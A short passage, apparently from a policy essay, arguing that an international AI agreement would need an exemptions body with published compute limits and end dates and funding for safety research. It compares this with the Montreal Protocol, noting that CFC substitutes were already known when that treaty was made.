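The agreement would need a separate body to decide on exemptions, each with a published limit on computing power and an end date. It would also need money for safety research, since methods that make further training safe are the closest thing to a substitute. Scher and colleagues think this research could take decades. The Montreal Protocol's engineers already knew many of the chemicals and processes that could replace CFCs, but nobody can yet give AI developers a comparable list.
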